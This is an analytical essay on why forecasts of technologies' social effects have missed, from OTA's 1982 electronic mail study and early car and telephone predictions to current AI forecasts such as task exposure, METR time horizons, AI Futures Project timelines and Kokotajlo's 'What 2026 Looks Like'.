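OTA concluded that at least two-thirds of the mail could be sent electronically. It expected mail volume to peak within ten years and to fall below its 1982 level in the 1990s. It also expected that large workforce cuts would be needed in the late 1980s or early 1990s.

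FedTech's *The Postal Service's 30-Year Relationship with Email* (2013) compared the forecast with what happened. First-class mail peaked in 2001 and total mail in 2006, and the total was still above its 1982 level in 2012. OTA was right about the direction but put the peak at least nine years too early for first-class mail and at least fourteen for all mail. It probably also dated the job cuts too early, because it tied jobs to mail volume. The two-thirds figure is hard to judge because it describes how much mail *could* move, not how much would.

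OTA's forecast looked wrong in 2001, when mail volume was at a record and a Postal Service spokeswoman, Susan Brennan, told *Wired* that "e-mail is not a threat". Within ten years, first-class mail had fallen by more than 30%.

OTA's models relied on a logistic curve, on which a new method spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. The forecast dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. If electronic mail starts with 1% of the market and the ratio of electronic to paper messages grows by 58% a year, electronic mail will have half the market in ten years. If the ratio grows by 26% a year, that will take twenty. After two years the shares would be about 2.5% and 1.6%, a difference easily missed in early figures. OTA warned readers that its models were highly sensitive to their starting assumptions and that the study did not predict the future.

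People tend to leave out such warnings when they quote forecasts. Caslon Analytics lists among its "clangers" a 1981 forecast by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that electronic mail would put two-thirds of postal workers out of work by 2000. The summary of GAO's *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force* (1981) more cautiously projects substantial losses of work over twenty years if the market grows as assumed. In comments printed in the report, the Postmaster General objected to using such models to forecast twenty years ahead.

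OTA did worse on a hybrid service in which customers sent a message by computer and the Postal Service printed and delivered it. OTA suggested planning for 7 to 17 billion messages annually after twenty years, well below an earlier estimate of 25 billion. The Postal Service's version, E-COM, opened in January 1982, charged 26 cents for a one-page letter, reportedly lost $5.25 on each, and closed in 1985.

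E-COM is an example of people modeling a new technology on an old one, because it turned electronic messages back into paper for letter carriers to deliver. OTA also used an old term for the technology, "mail", but that word helped its staff identify the institution that would lose business.

This is one report out of hundreds, and people may remember it because its main forecast eventually came true. It covers postal volume, rates and jobs, which are a small part of social life. OTA closed on 29 September 1995, after a Republican-led Congress withdrew its funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, critics argued that it duplicated the work of other bodies.

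### Collingridge's dilemma

Ogburn believed that slow adoption gave governments time to prepare. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this delay is much less useful than it looks. People can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they can't yet see which of its effects will matter. By the time the effects are obvious, factories, laws, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

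One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. Its members could have restricted cars easily but were worried about the wrong problem. American cities faced the other half of the dilemma in the 1920s. By then it was clear that cars were killing people, but carmakers, dealers and automobile clubs were powerful enough to fight restrictions.

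The postal study fits the dilemma less well. OTA warned that if the Postal Service waited for the mail to decline, most of its opportunities in electronic mail would have passed, which matches the second half of Collingridge's argument. But OTA foresaw the main effect about twenty years ahead, and the Postal Service had already begun to act. E-COM failed partly because the Postal Rate Commission refused to lower its price and the Justice Department feared that it broke antitrust law. Change was difficult even at an early stage because the new technology threatened an old institution.

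Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies and decisions that they could reverse cheaply after finding a mistake. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. His advice makes sense if foresight is poor, but it counts against some useful technologies. A telephone network that reaches every home is useful partly because everyone depends on it, and that dependence makes it hard to reverse.

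### Breadth without weights

Listing effects by area of social life helped forecasters consider more of them. The radio list covered churches, farms, schools and women's clubs, while Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations included very little about social life. A forecaster who has to write something under "religion" is less likely to overlook effects on churches. But this reduces only one kind of error, which is failing to mention a social change at all.

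A list of effects does not show which ones are large. Ogburn acknowledged in 1937 that it was sometimes easy to identify the direction of an effect but hard to tell whether it would be "significant or negligible". He once tried to estimate an invention's share of a change by counting causes. He reasoned that if four influences produce a change in one institution, each has a share of one in four. If six more then act on the next institution, the original invention's share falls to one in ten. He seems to have added the four and the six. If the first change were instead one of six equal influences on the second, the original invention's share would be a quarter of a sixth, or 1 in 24. Both calculations assume that all influences are equally strong, but a forecaster most needs to find out how strong each one is.

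Effects also alter each other. Forecasters invented the cross-impact matrix in the 1960s to account for this. They gave each possible event a probability, then asked how much the event would raise or lower the probability of every other event if it happened. The number of judgments grows quickly with the number of events. The 21 areas in Ogburn's aviation book would require 420 judgments (21 × 20). The 150 effects of radio would require 22,350, and experts would have to guess nearly all of them.

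In *Futurism*, a review for the US Navy's research office, Oxenfeldt (1973) doubted that anyone understood these connections well enough to make valid forecasts of a whole society, and he did not expect much improvement by 2000. He thought forecasts of a single sector and a measurable quantity might come fairly close. Critics could calculate how many years off OTA's forecast was because it gave a number of letters, but nobody can do this for the claim that radio made campaign speeches more logical.

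## Did old categories cause the misses? Experiments and rival explanations

Forecasters chose their own words, so the historical record can't show whether those words caused their mistakes. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning descriptions to people at random. A few experiments come close, though none asked people to forecast how a technology would change society.

### A camera or a scanner

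In *What Is It?*, Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001) tested how a familiar category affects what people expect of an unfamiliar product. The product was a digital camera, which none of the 40 people in a pretest had used or seen.

In the first experiment, 128 American undergraduates spent 45 seconds looking at each of two advertisements for the camera. One headline compared it to an ordinary camera, and the other compared it to a computer scanner. Each student saw the advertisements in random order. The researchers then showed the students a plan of an electronics shop and asked where they would look for the product.

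Among students who answered after seeing only one advertisement, 74% of those who saw the camera version chose the camera department, compared with 32% of those who saw the scanner version. Other students answered after seeing both, so they all had the same information, but the order still mattered. Of those who saw the camera version first, 59% chose the camera department, compared with 35% of those who saw it second.

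The students also chose, from three prints scored 1 to 3, the one that best matched the picture quality they expected. Among those who had seen both advertisements before choosing a department, students who chose the camera department expected better pictures than those who chose the computer department, averaging 1.79 against 1.41. This evidence is weaker because the researchers assigned the advertisements at random, but the students chose the department themselves. Students who already doubted the pictures may have been more likely to choose the computer department.

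The second experiment, with 83 students, used advertisements that explained which part of each comparison applied. The product took pictures like a camera and processed them like a scanner. Students who answered after both advertisements still leaned towards whichever they had seen first, by 57% to 31%. Moreau and colleagues report that this gap was not statistically significant, but it was as large as in the first experiment, and the sample was smaller. The explanation made more difference to expected quality. Students who had chosen a department before reading the second advertisement now expected about the same quality whichever they had chosen (1.55 against 1.50).

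This is the best experimental evidence that an old category can shape what people expect of a new technology. But picture quality is a direct effect of the technology, and nobody asked the students about social changes, such as whether families would stop printing photographs or what teenagers would do with a camera that cost nothing to use. A student with 45 seconds also has much less information than a journalist in 1900 who had ridden in a car.

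### What people forget to put under "other"

Old categories might also mislead forecasters by giving them an incomplete list of things to consider. Someone who thinks of a carriage will think of speed, hay, stables and manure, and may not notice that courtship is missing. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people notice such gaps, using a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches.

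Their tree covered the reasons a car might fail to start. Some people saw the full version, which had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Others saw a version missing three of the six named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions included a warning that the listed categories probably didn't cover everything.

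If people had noticed the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' share into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how much they actually moved.

| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the short tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
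| College students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the missing branches had accounted for 39 of every 100 failures, but "other" rose by only about 6. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, recovered about 40% of what was missing, compared with 16% for students who saw the same short tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems harsh given these figures, though only 29 mechanics took part.

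The same team replicated the result in a second study, and also found that people who saw the short tree thought a starting failure from any cause was less likely. By analogy, a forecaster with a short list of effects may underestimate the total change a technology will bring, as well as overlook particular changes. According to the abstract of the 1978 paper, *Fault trees*, people also gave a branch more weight when the researchers split it in two.

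The students might have reasonably kept "other" small if they assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the important causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and found that it explained none of the error. Their results mostly supported a different explanation, that people judge a cause to be likely when it comes easily to mind. Confusion about which branch a cause belonged to added to the error.

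These results fit the Pew and Elon University question about the internet and intelligence, which offered experts nothing about emotion. The results don't show that *old* categories are worse than new ones, since any short list would have the same effect. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred up-to-date innovations and still included very little about social life.

Slovic and colleagues also describe engineers who understood dams and levees, and weren't misled by any comparison, but didn't consider how people would respond to them. Dams and levees made floods rarer, so people felt safe and built on the flood plain. When a flood did come, it destroyed so much more that average yearly losses were higher than before.

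### When comparisons help

Comparing a new case with old ones can also improve a forecast. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts and asked what the parties would decide. Experts who used their unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator then used their answers to work out forecasts, which were right 46% of the time.

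The figure rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. That group was self-selected, so its members may have done better partly because they knew more. Knowledge alone seems an unlikely explanation, though. Green and Armstrong's earlier study, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, and the experts' unaided judgment did little better than guessing.

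Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, gives a similar figure of 45% for structured analogies, but it comes from the same research program, so it isn't an independent replication. The most accurate method in the thesis was role-playing, which was right 62% of the time. People acted out the conflict, and the researcher used their decision as the forecast.

A conflict has a limited number of possible outcomes and ends within months or years, whereas a technology can have effects nobody has thought to list. The results still count against a general rule that thinking in terms of old cases keeps people from seeing what is new. The method works by having experts say how the old case resembles the new one and how it turned out. In Moreau and colleagues' second experiment, spelling out the comparison also weakened the influence of the first label.

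### Models that have read nothing recent

Researchers also have a newer way to study what people in the past could have foreseen, which is to train a language model only on text from before a chosen date so that its answers can't draw on later events. Asking an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1900 is a poor substitute. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that such prompts produce convincing results. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that they work especially badly when later knowledge is related to a question only as a cause or consequence, as it is when the question is what cars will do to cities.

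Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, is the largest of the new models that their developers have described in detail. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They then measured how well the model predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions were worse for events after 1930 than for earlier ones. The decline was steepest for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

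*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) ran a similar test on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, using models with several cutoff dates. Surprise was already rising shortly before each model's cutoff. This suggests that the measure depends partly on how much people had written about an event, since they had had little time to discuss the most recent ones. A description of a 1960s event also contains names and words that don't appear in earlier texts. High surprise therefore doesn't show that a model failed to foresee a social change, and most events in such lists are not social changes.

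Direct questions give weaker evidence. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, asked about 2026, described a Europe of a billion people with railways everywhere and steamships that crossed from London to New York in ten days. The fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days in 1930, so the answer was out of date even for that year, probably because much of the model's training text was decades older. We can infer little from it about what an informed person in 1930 would have predicted.

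Talkie's training data also included some text from after its cutoff, and Levine and colleagues found that the model could therefore produce details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Yet when someone asked whether a second world war was coming, its answer was no. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticizes the developers for making claims about prediction without publishing enough for other researchers to repeat the work.

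Another project does seem to show a model describing new things in old terms. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a much smaller model on British and American text from 1800 to 1875 and prompted it with modern words. For "airplane" it produced a passage about a useless device and an air pump. For "internet" it wrote about the sea, and for "computer" it described an enlarged lung full of pus. They interpret the lung passage as the result of a historically plausible chain of associations, from computing to vital statistics to disease.

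That reading is generous, because a small model may have continued an unfamiliar word with text from the medical books in its training data. The prompts also didn't describe the device, whereas people who called the telephone a speaking telegraph knew what it did.

A better test of the claim would use the same kind of model, trained on text from before 1900. Researchers could describe a motor vehicle to it as a horseless carriage in half the runs and as a private machine that covers twenty miles in an hour in the other half. They could then count how often the answers mentioned suburbs, traffic or accidents, using a list fixed beforehand. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models of this type, mentions a family called Ranke-4B with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, which would also show how the answers changed as people learned more. There is some evidence that dated models can forecast. Kelly,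 Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, found that investment portfolios built from such models performed almost as well as those built from models that had seen later text. But stock prices respond to news much sooner than families or cities respond to a machine. The experiment would also show how wording affects a model's text, not how it affects a person.

### Other explanations for the misses

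Many of the misses in the historical record would have happened even if the forecaster had described the technology in new terms, because something else explains them as well or better.

The missing-complements explanation fits the electric factory best, because engineers proposed a motor for every machine long before cheaper power and new plant made the productivity gains possible. The car similarly needed roads and filling stations. Missing complements explain why so many good forecasts came true late, but better roads would not have made *The Spectator*'s prediction of lighter traffic come true, so they don't explain forecasts that pointed in the wrong direction.

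That prediction best supports the explanation based on price and scale, because low prices put far more vehicles on the road than the writer expected. The 1899 newspaper article made the same mistake even though it predicted that every man would own a car, so the carriage comparison isn't the whole explanation. People often find it hard to imagine quantities beyond their experience. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that managers on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses they needed to consider.

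Political choice can explain why forecasters missed the change in American streets, since a forecaster in 1900 would have had to predict whether pedestrians or motorists would win their dispute in the 1920s. It is a weaker defence of Gifford Pinchot's forecast about electricity, because Henry Ford did try village factories.

Commercial interest probably explains why the motoring press wrote so much about clean streets and so little about the harm cars did. It explains silence about harm better than silence about a profitable use. Telephone companies would have profited from long family calls between cities, yet they advertised long distance as a faster telegram for about thirty years. The old category of the telegram is a stronger explanation for that than commercial interest.

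Price is a rival explanation even here. When the line between New York and Chicago opened in 1892, a five-minute call cost $9, close to a week's pay for many workers. At that price, few families would have called to exchange news, whatever the advertisements suggested. The telegraph comparison is a more convincing explanation for the later part of the delay.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts generally get worse as the time horizon lengthens. This is the most natural explanation for why H. G. Wells didn't foresee women taking paid jobs in nearly the same numbers as men, a change that took most of a century. But a long horizon can't explain why social effects are harder to foresee than machines. Holden Karnofsky's totals include only predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, and Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein still did worse on the economy and culture than on technology.

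The most general explanation comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because we can't know today what we will only learn tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. If he was right, forecasters would have missed a great deal whatever words they had used.

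Social media fits Popper's argument best because it relied on inventions, such as the "like" button and ranked feeds, that did not exist when most of the forecasts were made. The argument is weaker for suburbs, which railways and trolleys had already produced by 1900. Popper accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen if certain conditions held. Wells's forecast about cities was conditional on commuters keeping to an hour's journey.

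### The forecasts side by side

The table below lists sixteen forecasts from the histories of the telephone, the car, electrification and the internet. "Old" means the forecaster reasoned from something the technology replaced or resembled.

| Forecast | Terms used | Effect stated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Graham Bell, 1878 | Old: gas and water mains | Wires will connect any two buildings, and later cities | Right, but undated |
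| William Preece, 1878 | Old: errand boys | Britain will have less need of telephones than America | Wrong about what people would use them for |
| Chicago telephone directory, 1892 | Old: mail and telegraph | Long distance will replace slower messages | Right for business, but missed family calls |
| *The Spectator*, 1895 | Old: a carriage without its horse | Traffic will ease | Wrong direction |
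| *The Horseless Age*, 1896 | Old: horseless carriage | Suburbs will be easier to reach, and fewer people will breed horses | Right |
| Newspaper article, 1899 | Other: an automobile for every man | Cars will move freely through quiet streets | Wrong |
| Wells, 1901 | Old: a much faster horse | Cities will spread over whole regions | Right direction, but too large |
| Thomas Edison, 1912 | Other: the housewife as "domestic engineer" | Less housework and wider careers for women | Wrong for decades on full-time housewives' hours, right on careers |
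| National Electric Light Association, 1912 | Old: an electric servant | Appliances will stand in for scarce servants | Right, but housewives took over much of the servants' work |
| Pinchot, 1925 | Other: Giant Power, unlike steam | Industry will leave crowded cities | Wrong for at least a generation |
| Lewis Mumford, 1934 | Other: a "neotechnic" age | Factories will be small and scattered | Mostly wrong |
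| Institute for the Future, 1982 | Old: telephone and television combined | Home working, friendships based on interests, data collected on users | Mostly right, but home working came later |
| James Cappio, 1994 | Other: many-to-many communication | Distant people will form groups, and nobody will need an entertainment industry | Right on groups, wrong on the industry |
| John Perry Barlow, 1994 | Other: unlike any earlier property | Lawmakers can't adapt copyright to digital works | Mostly wrong |
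| Clifford Stoll, 1995 | Old: a shopping mall | People won't shop online | Wrong |
| Esther Dyson, 1995 | Old: a shopping mall | Online spaces will become places to meet | Right |

Of the ten forecasts that used old terms, five were right or mostly right (Bell, *The Horseless Age*, Wells, the Institute for the Future and Dyson), two were mixed and three were wrong. Of the six that used other terms, none was simply right, two were mixed and four were wrong. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true.

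The difference isn't good evidence that old terms help. If five correct forecasts were scattered at random among the sixteen, all five would fall among the ten in old terms about 6% of the time (252 ÷ 4,368). That calculation assumes a random sample, but these forecasts survive because somebody found them interesting. Several rows are also debatable. Wells could count as using new terms, since his argument was really about speed. Moving him would give four right out of nine in old terms and one out of seven in other terms.

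The table has a more serious gap. It includes only forecasts that stated some effect, but the claim is partly about people who stated none. Charles Foster's forecast of electric carriages and John Elfreth Watkins's list of motor vehicles are examples in old terms. Counting them would make the old terms look worse, but forecasts in other terms that stated no effect would have to be counted too.

The rows suggest that using an old comparison mattered less than which feature of the old thing the forecaster carried over. Stoll and Dyson both started from a shopping mall, but only Dyson asked why people went there. Forecasters who start from the old thing's job, as Preece did with errand boys, tend to miss new uses because they have already decided what the new thing is for. Those who start from a limit the old thing imposed, such as how far a horse could go in an hour, naturally go on to ask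 what people would do without it.

Old categories therefore remain a good explanation for some forecasts that pointed in the wrong direction, such as Preece's and Stoll's, and for some uses that people neglected. The clearest examples of neglect are sociable telephone calls and, according to Jamais Cascio, the internet's effect on emotion. Evidence of both was available at the time, in a telephone manager's 1909 survey of gossip calls and in the chat programs people used before the web.

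## What current AI forecasts count, and how they have done on social effects

AI forecasters mostly publish numbers. Economists count the tasks in today's jobs that AI could do faster. Engineers count the hours of human work that an AI can complete, and one research group estimates when a company would rather keep its AI than its researchers. All three measures describe AI in old terms, by comparing it with the workers it may replace. Judging by forecasts of older technologies, using old terms seems to matter less than what the forecaster asks next. H. G. Wells, for example, compared trains with horses by their speed and went on to ask where people would live.

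### Tasks that AI could speed up

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, is the best-known estimate of task exposure, the share of a job's present tasks that AI could do or speed up. They used a US government database that divides about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes a person, with no loss of quality. They separated the tasks for which an ordinary chat program would be enough from those that would need more software built around the model.

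Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, with 3 in the first group, 8 in the second and 9 in neither. Counting only the first group gives an exposure of 15%, and counting both gives 55%. The researchers' middle measure gives the second group half weight, for an exposure of 7 out of 20, or 35%. They concluded that about 80% of American workers had jobs in which AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and about 19% had jobs in which it could affect at least half. Better-paid jobs tended to score higher.

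Eloundou and colleagues could calculate this before most companies had adopted the technology, which is the main argument for the unit. They said they were not predicting when companies would adopt it. Later indexes follow the same approach. Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, cites one that the International Labour Organization published in 2025. According to that index, one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure, and the organization expects AI to change jobs more often than replace them.

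Exposure indicates where AI could save time but not what people will do with the time or who will do the remaining work. A similar index for housework in 1912 would have correctly given very high scores to washing clothes, carrying water and beating rugs. But housewives' hours barely fell for decades, partly because they took over work that servants had done. An exposure index also can't include tasks that nobody does yet.

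### From tasks to national output

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) turned exposure into a forecast by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He assumed that 19.9% of tasks were exposed and that companies would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with AI assistants suggested that they cut labour costs by about 27%. Because labour is only part of the cost of a task, he put the total saving at 14.4%.

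Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives about 0.66% more output from the same labour and capital over a decade. He lowered this to 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Acemoglu's method is useful because anyone who expects a larger gain has to explain which of his numbers is wrong. If companies used AI on every exposed task, for example, the gain would rise to about 2.9%. His assumption that they would use it on only 23% of those tasks is an obvious one to question, since the figure came from a study of computer vision, not language models. His estimate of cost savings is based on models that are now several years old.

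Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out the gains from reorganizing work, which in electrified factories were far larger than the savings on energy. He discusses new tasks separately, and warns that some, such as designing manipulative online services, could raise measured output while making people worse off. Factories took decades to reorganize, so his estimate could be about right for ten years but too low for the long run.

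### Hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR gave models 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated the human time for each. Models usually succeeded at tasks that take people a few minutes and usually failed at those that take many hours. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

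In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours in 21 months. The unit is useful because it puts very weak and very strong models on one scale, whereas many tests become too easy within a year or two.

The unit is of little use for predicting how companies will use the models. A 50% chance of success is too low for most jobs, and the test tasks are self-contained, with results that a program can check. Office workers also get requests that only someone who knows the client can understand. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists the link between benchmark scores and real-world capabilities among the things the organization was still trying to understand.

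The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, used the time horizon to predict when AI would automate coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defended this measure as the best single piece of evidence, despite its flaws. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be. Forecasters also disagree about whether to expect the horizon to double faster over time.

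### Replacing the researchers

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by comparing an AI with a company's staff. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The bar is higher for a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

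In August the group's preferred method for predicting when the first milestone would be reached used coding uplift, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI. The method assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. If engineers work twice as fast today, uplift minus one is 1. If that doubled every six months (an invented rate), they would work three times as fast after six months, five times after a year and nine times after eighteen months.

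The forecasts changed sharply in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, or about 2^0.8. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecaster had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

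All six of the update's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They defend this unit by saying that once AI can do AI research, they expect each advance to speed up the next, so the date when this happens would affect almost everything else. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would affect the world more than the Industrial Revolution did.

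If they are right, forecasts about particular industries matter much less. But the milestone concerns one department of one company, and doesn't tell us what would happen to families, towns or courts. The date also assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose, although Lifland and colleagues urge companies and governments to do so. Slowing it is the political decision that could change the forecast most.

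### Adoption and institutions

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to forecast adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, the first uses of those products and their spread through the economy. They expect that spread to take decades, because people, companies and laws change slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects.

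"AI as Normal Technology" argues for measuring AI by its use because a technology changes society when people use it, however capable it was beforehand. The paper cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. It also cites the slow electrification of factories.

"Normal technology" is a deliberately chosen old category. It helps forecasters notice the need for complements such as new workflows and safety rules, but it gives only a rough idea of how fast AI will spread and doesn't identify the particular changes that will follow. Electricity and the internet spread at very different speeds, so comparing AI to them is consistent with quite different forecasts.

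*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, directly forecasts changes in institutions. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. A government depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, so it has some reason to keep them healthy and content. If AI did most of the work, a government could get most of its taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to respond to voters, so people might lose influence even if they kept the vote.

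The unit here is how much an institution depends on human participation. The argument for using it is that other units would miss this risk, because ordinary competition would be enough to cause it, even if every AI followed its instructions and no company made an unusual mistake. A similar argument already exists about governments that rely on oil revenue, so this is another case of old categories helping people think about social effects.

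Kulveit and colleagues come closest to forecasting a social reorganization, but nobody can yet say how well they have done, because they give no dates or amounts to check. Their forecast also depends on a chain of several steps, like Joseph Coates's table that led from television to divorce, and a government could interrupt the chain by taxing AI and protecting voters' power.

### What Kokotajlo expected of 2026

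The best record to check is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He meant it as his best guess at a detailed story and expected parts of it to be wrong.

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) scores the forecast's first three years on the scale that Arb Research used for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. The share of predictions that were completely correct fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024, for a total of 19 of 35. Of the rest, nine were partly right or ambiguous and seven were wrong. These scores are rough, since the scorer spent about an hour on them and the post's printed totals don't match its yearly rows.

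The scorer had the impression that the technical predictions were better than those about society, but didn't count the two groups separately. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo, and their conversation supports that impression. The table lists the main predictions they discussed, plus one the 2025 scorer picked out, about the largest training run.

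| Prediction made in 2021 | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In 2023, revenue is high enough to recover training costs within about a year | Technology business | Right |
| In 2024, the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Capability | About right |
| By 2024, the US and China are in a battle over chips | Policy | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| In 2024, new factories ease the chip shortage | Industry | Wrong |
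| In 2025, developers care more about running models longer, in "bureaucracies", than about size | Capability | Right |
| In 2026, AI assistants finally work | Capability | Right, though game-playing had little to do with it |
| In 2026, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | Use | Too low, since more than a billion do |
| From 2024, AI propaganda grows quickly | Social | Much less than forecast, as far as anyone can tell |
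| By 2026, the internet splits into territories with their own censorship | Social | Wrong |
| By 2026, chatbots discuss their own feelings and a shared story about them develops | Social | Partly right |

Collier and Kokotajlo chose which predictions to discuss, so the table is not a representative sample of the essay. Even so, the contrast between the technical and social forecasts is large. Kokotajlo got most of the steps in AI development right, and nearly in the right years, which he attributes partly to luck. He was also right that a great many people would use chatbots. He was wrong in his most ambitious social forecast, that conservatives and liberals would live in different parts of the internet with separate email, payments and news.

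Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists the propaganda forecast among the misses, in an otherwise admiring review. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so his review is not independent.

Kokotajlo's explanation for the failure has little to do with how he described AI. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to lean left and moderated content accordingly. He assumed they would use AI to do more of this and that conservatives would build their own services in response. Instead, the companies moderated less, some backed Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. The outcome depended on political choices, as the future of American streets did in 1900.

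Kokotajlo concedes that he was probably wrong. He also thinks the propaganda may have grown in ways no one can measure, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. That is possible, but it makes the forecast impossible to disprove.

He used some old terms, such as "bureaucracies" for groups of cooperating AIs in which one AI would call on others and some would review the others' work. Developers later built AI agents in much this way. The old word helped him make one of his best forecasts because it captured a useful feature, division of labour.

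Kokotajlo's comparison with game-playing AI was less useful. He expected developers to train assistants on strategy games and then sell companions that would play video games with their users, but developers trained the assistants on mathematics, coding and web research. He says he should have done more arithmetic on the business side, because processing a game's images is expensive and few people would pay for it. The early forecasters of traffic had not done a similar calculation either.

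In 2021 he predicted that companies would make chatbots deny having feelings, and that users would find this so boring that the companies would relent. In October 2023 he changed his mind because he thought a few large companies could resist what their customers wanted. By 2026 companies had diverged, with Anthropic leaving the question open and OpenAI presenting its chatbot more as a tool, so his first forecast was closer than his revision.

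### Panels that score capability

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 80 experts on various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, four of its questions about AI had answers. Three were about scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

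Both groups had expected much slower progress. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% probability, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

These results only partly resemble Kokotajlo's. He got capabilities roughly right, while many others underestimated them. The panel's record doesn't show whether people who forecast capabilities well also forecast social effects well, because none of those four questions was about a social effect.

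In 2025 the institute began a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, that does include such questions. Its experts' median forecast is that AI will assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and that 15% of adults will use it for companionship every day. Both forecasts have a number and a date, so scorers can check them, but not for several years. The companionship forecast comes closest to a second-order effect, but it doesn't cover how those conversations affect friendships or marriages.

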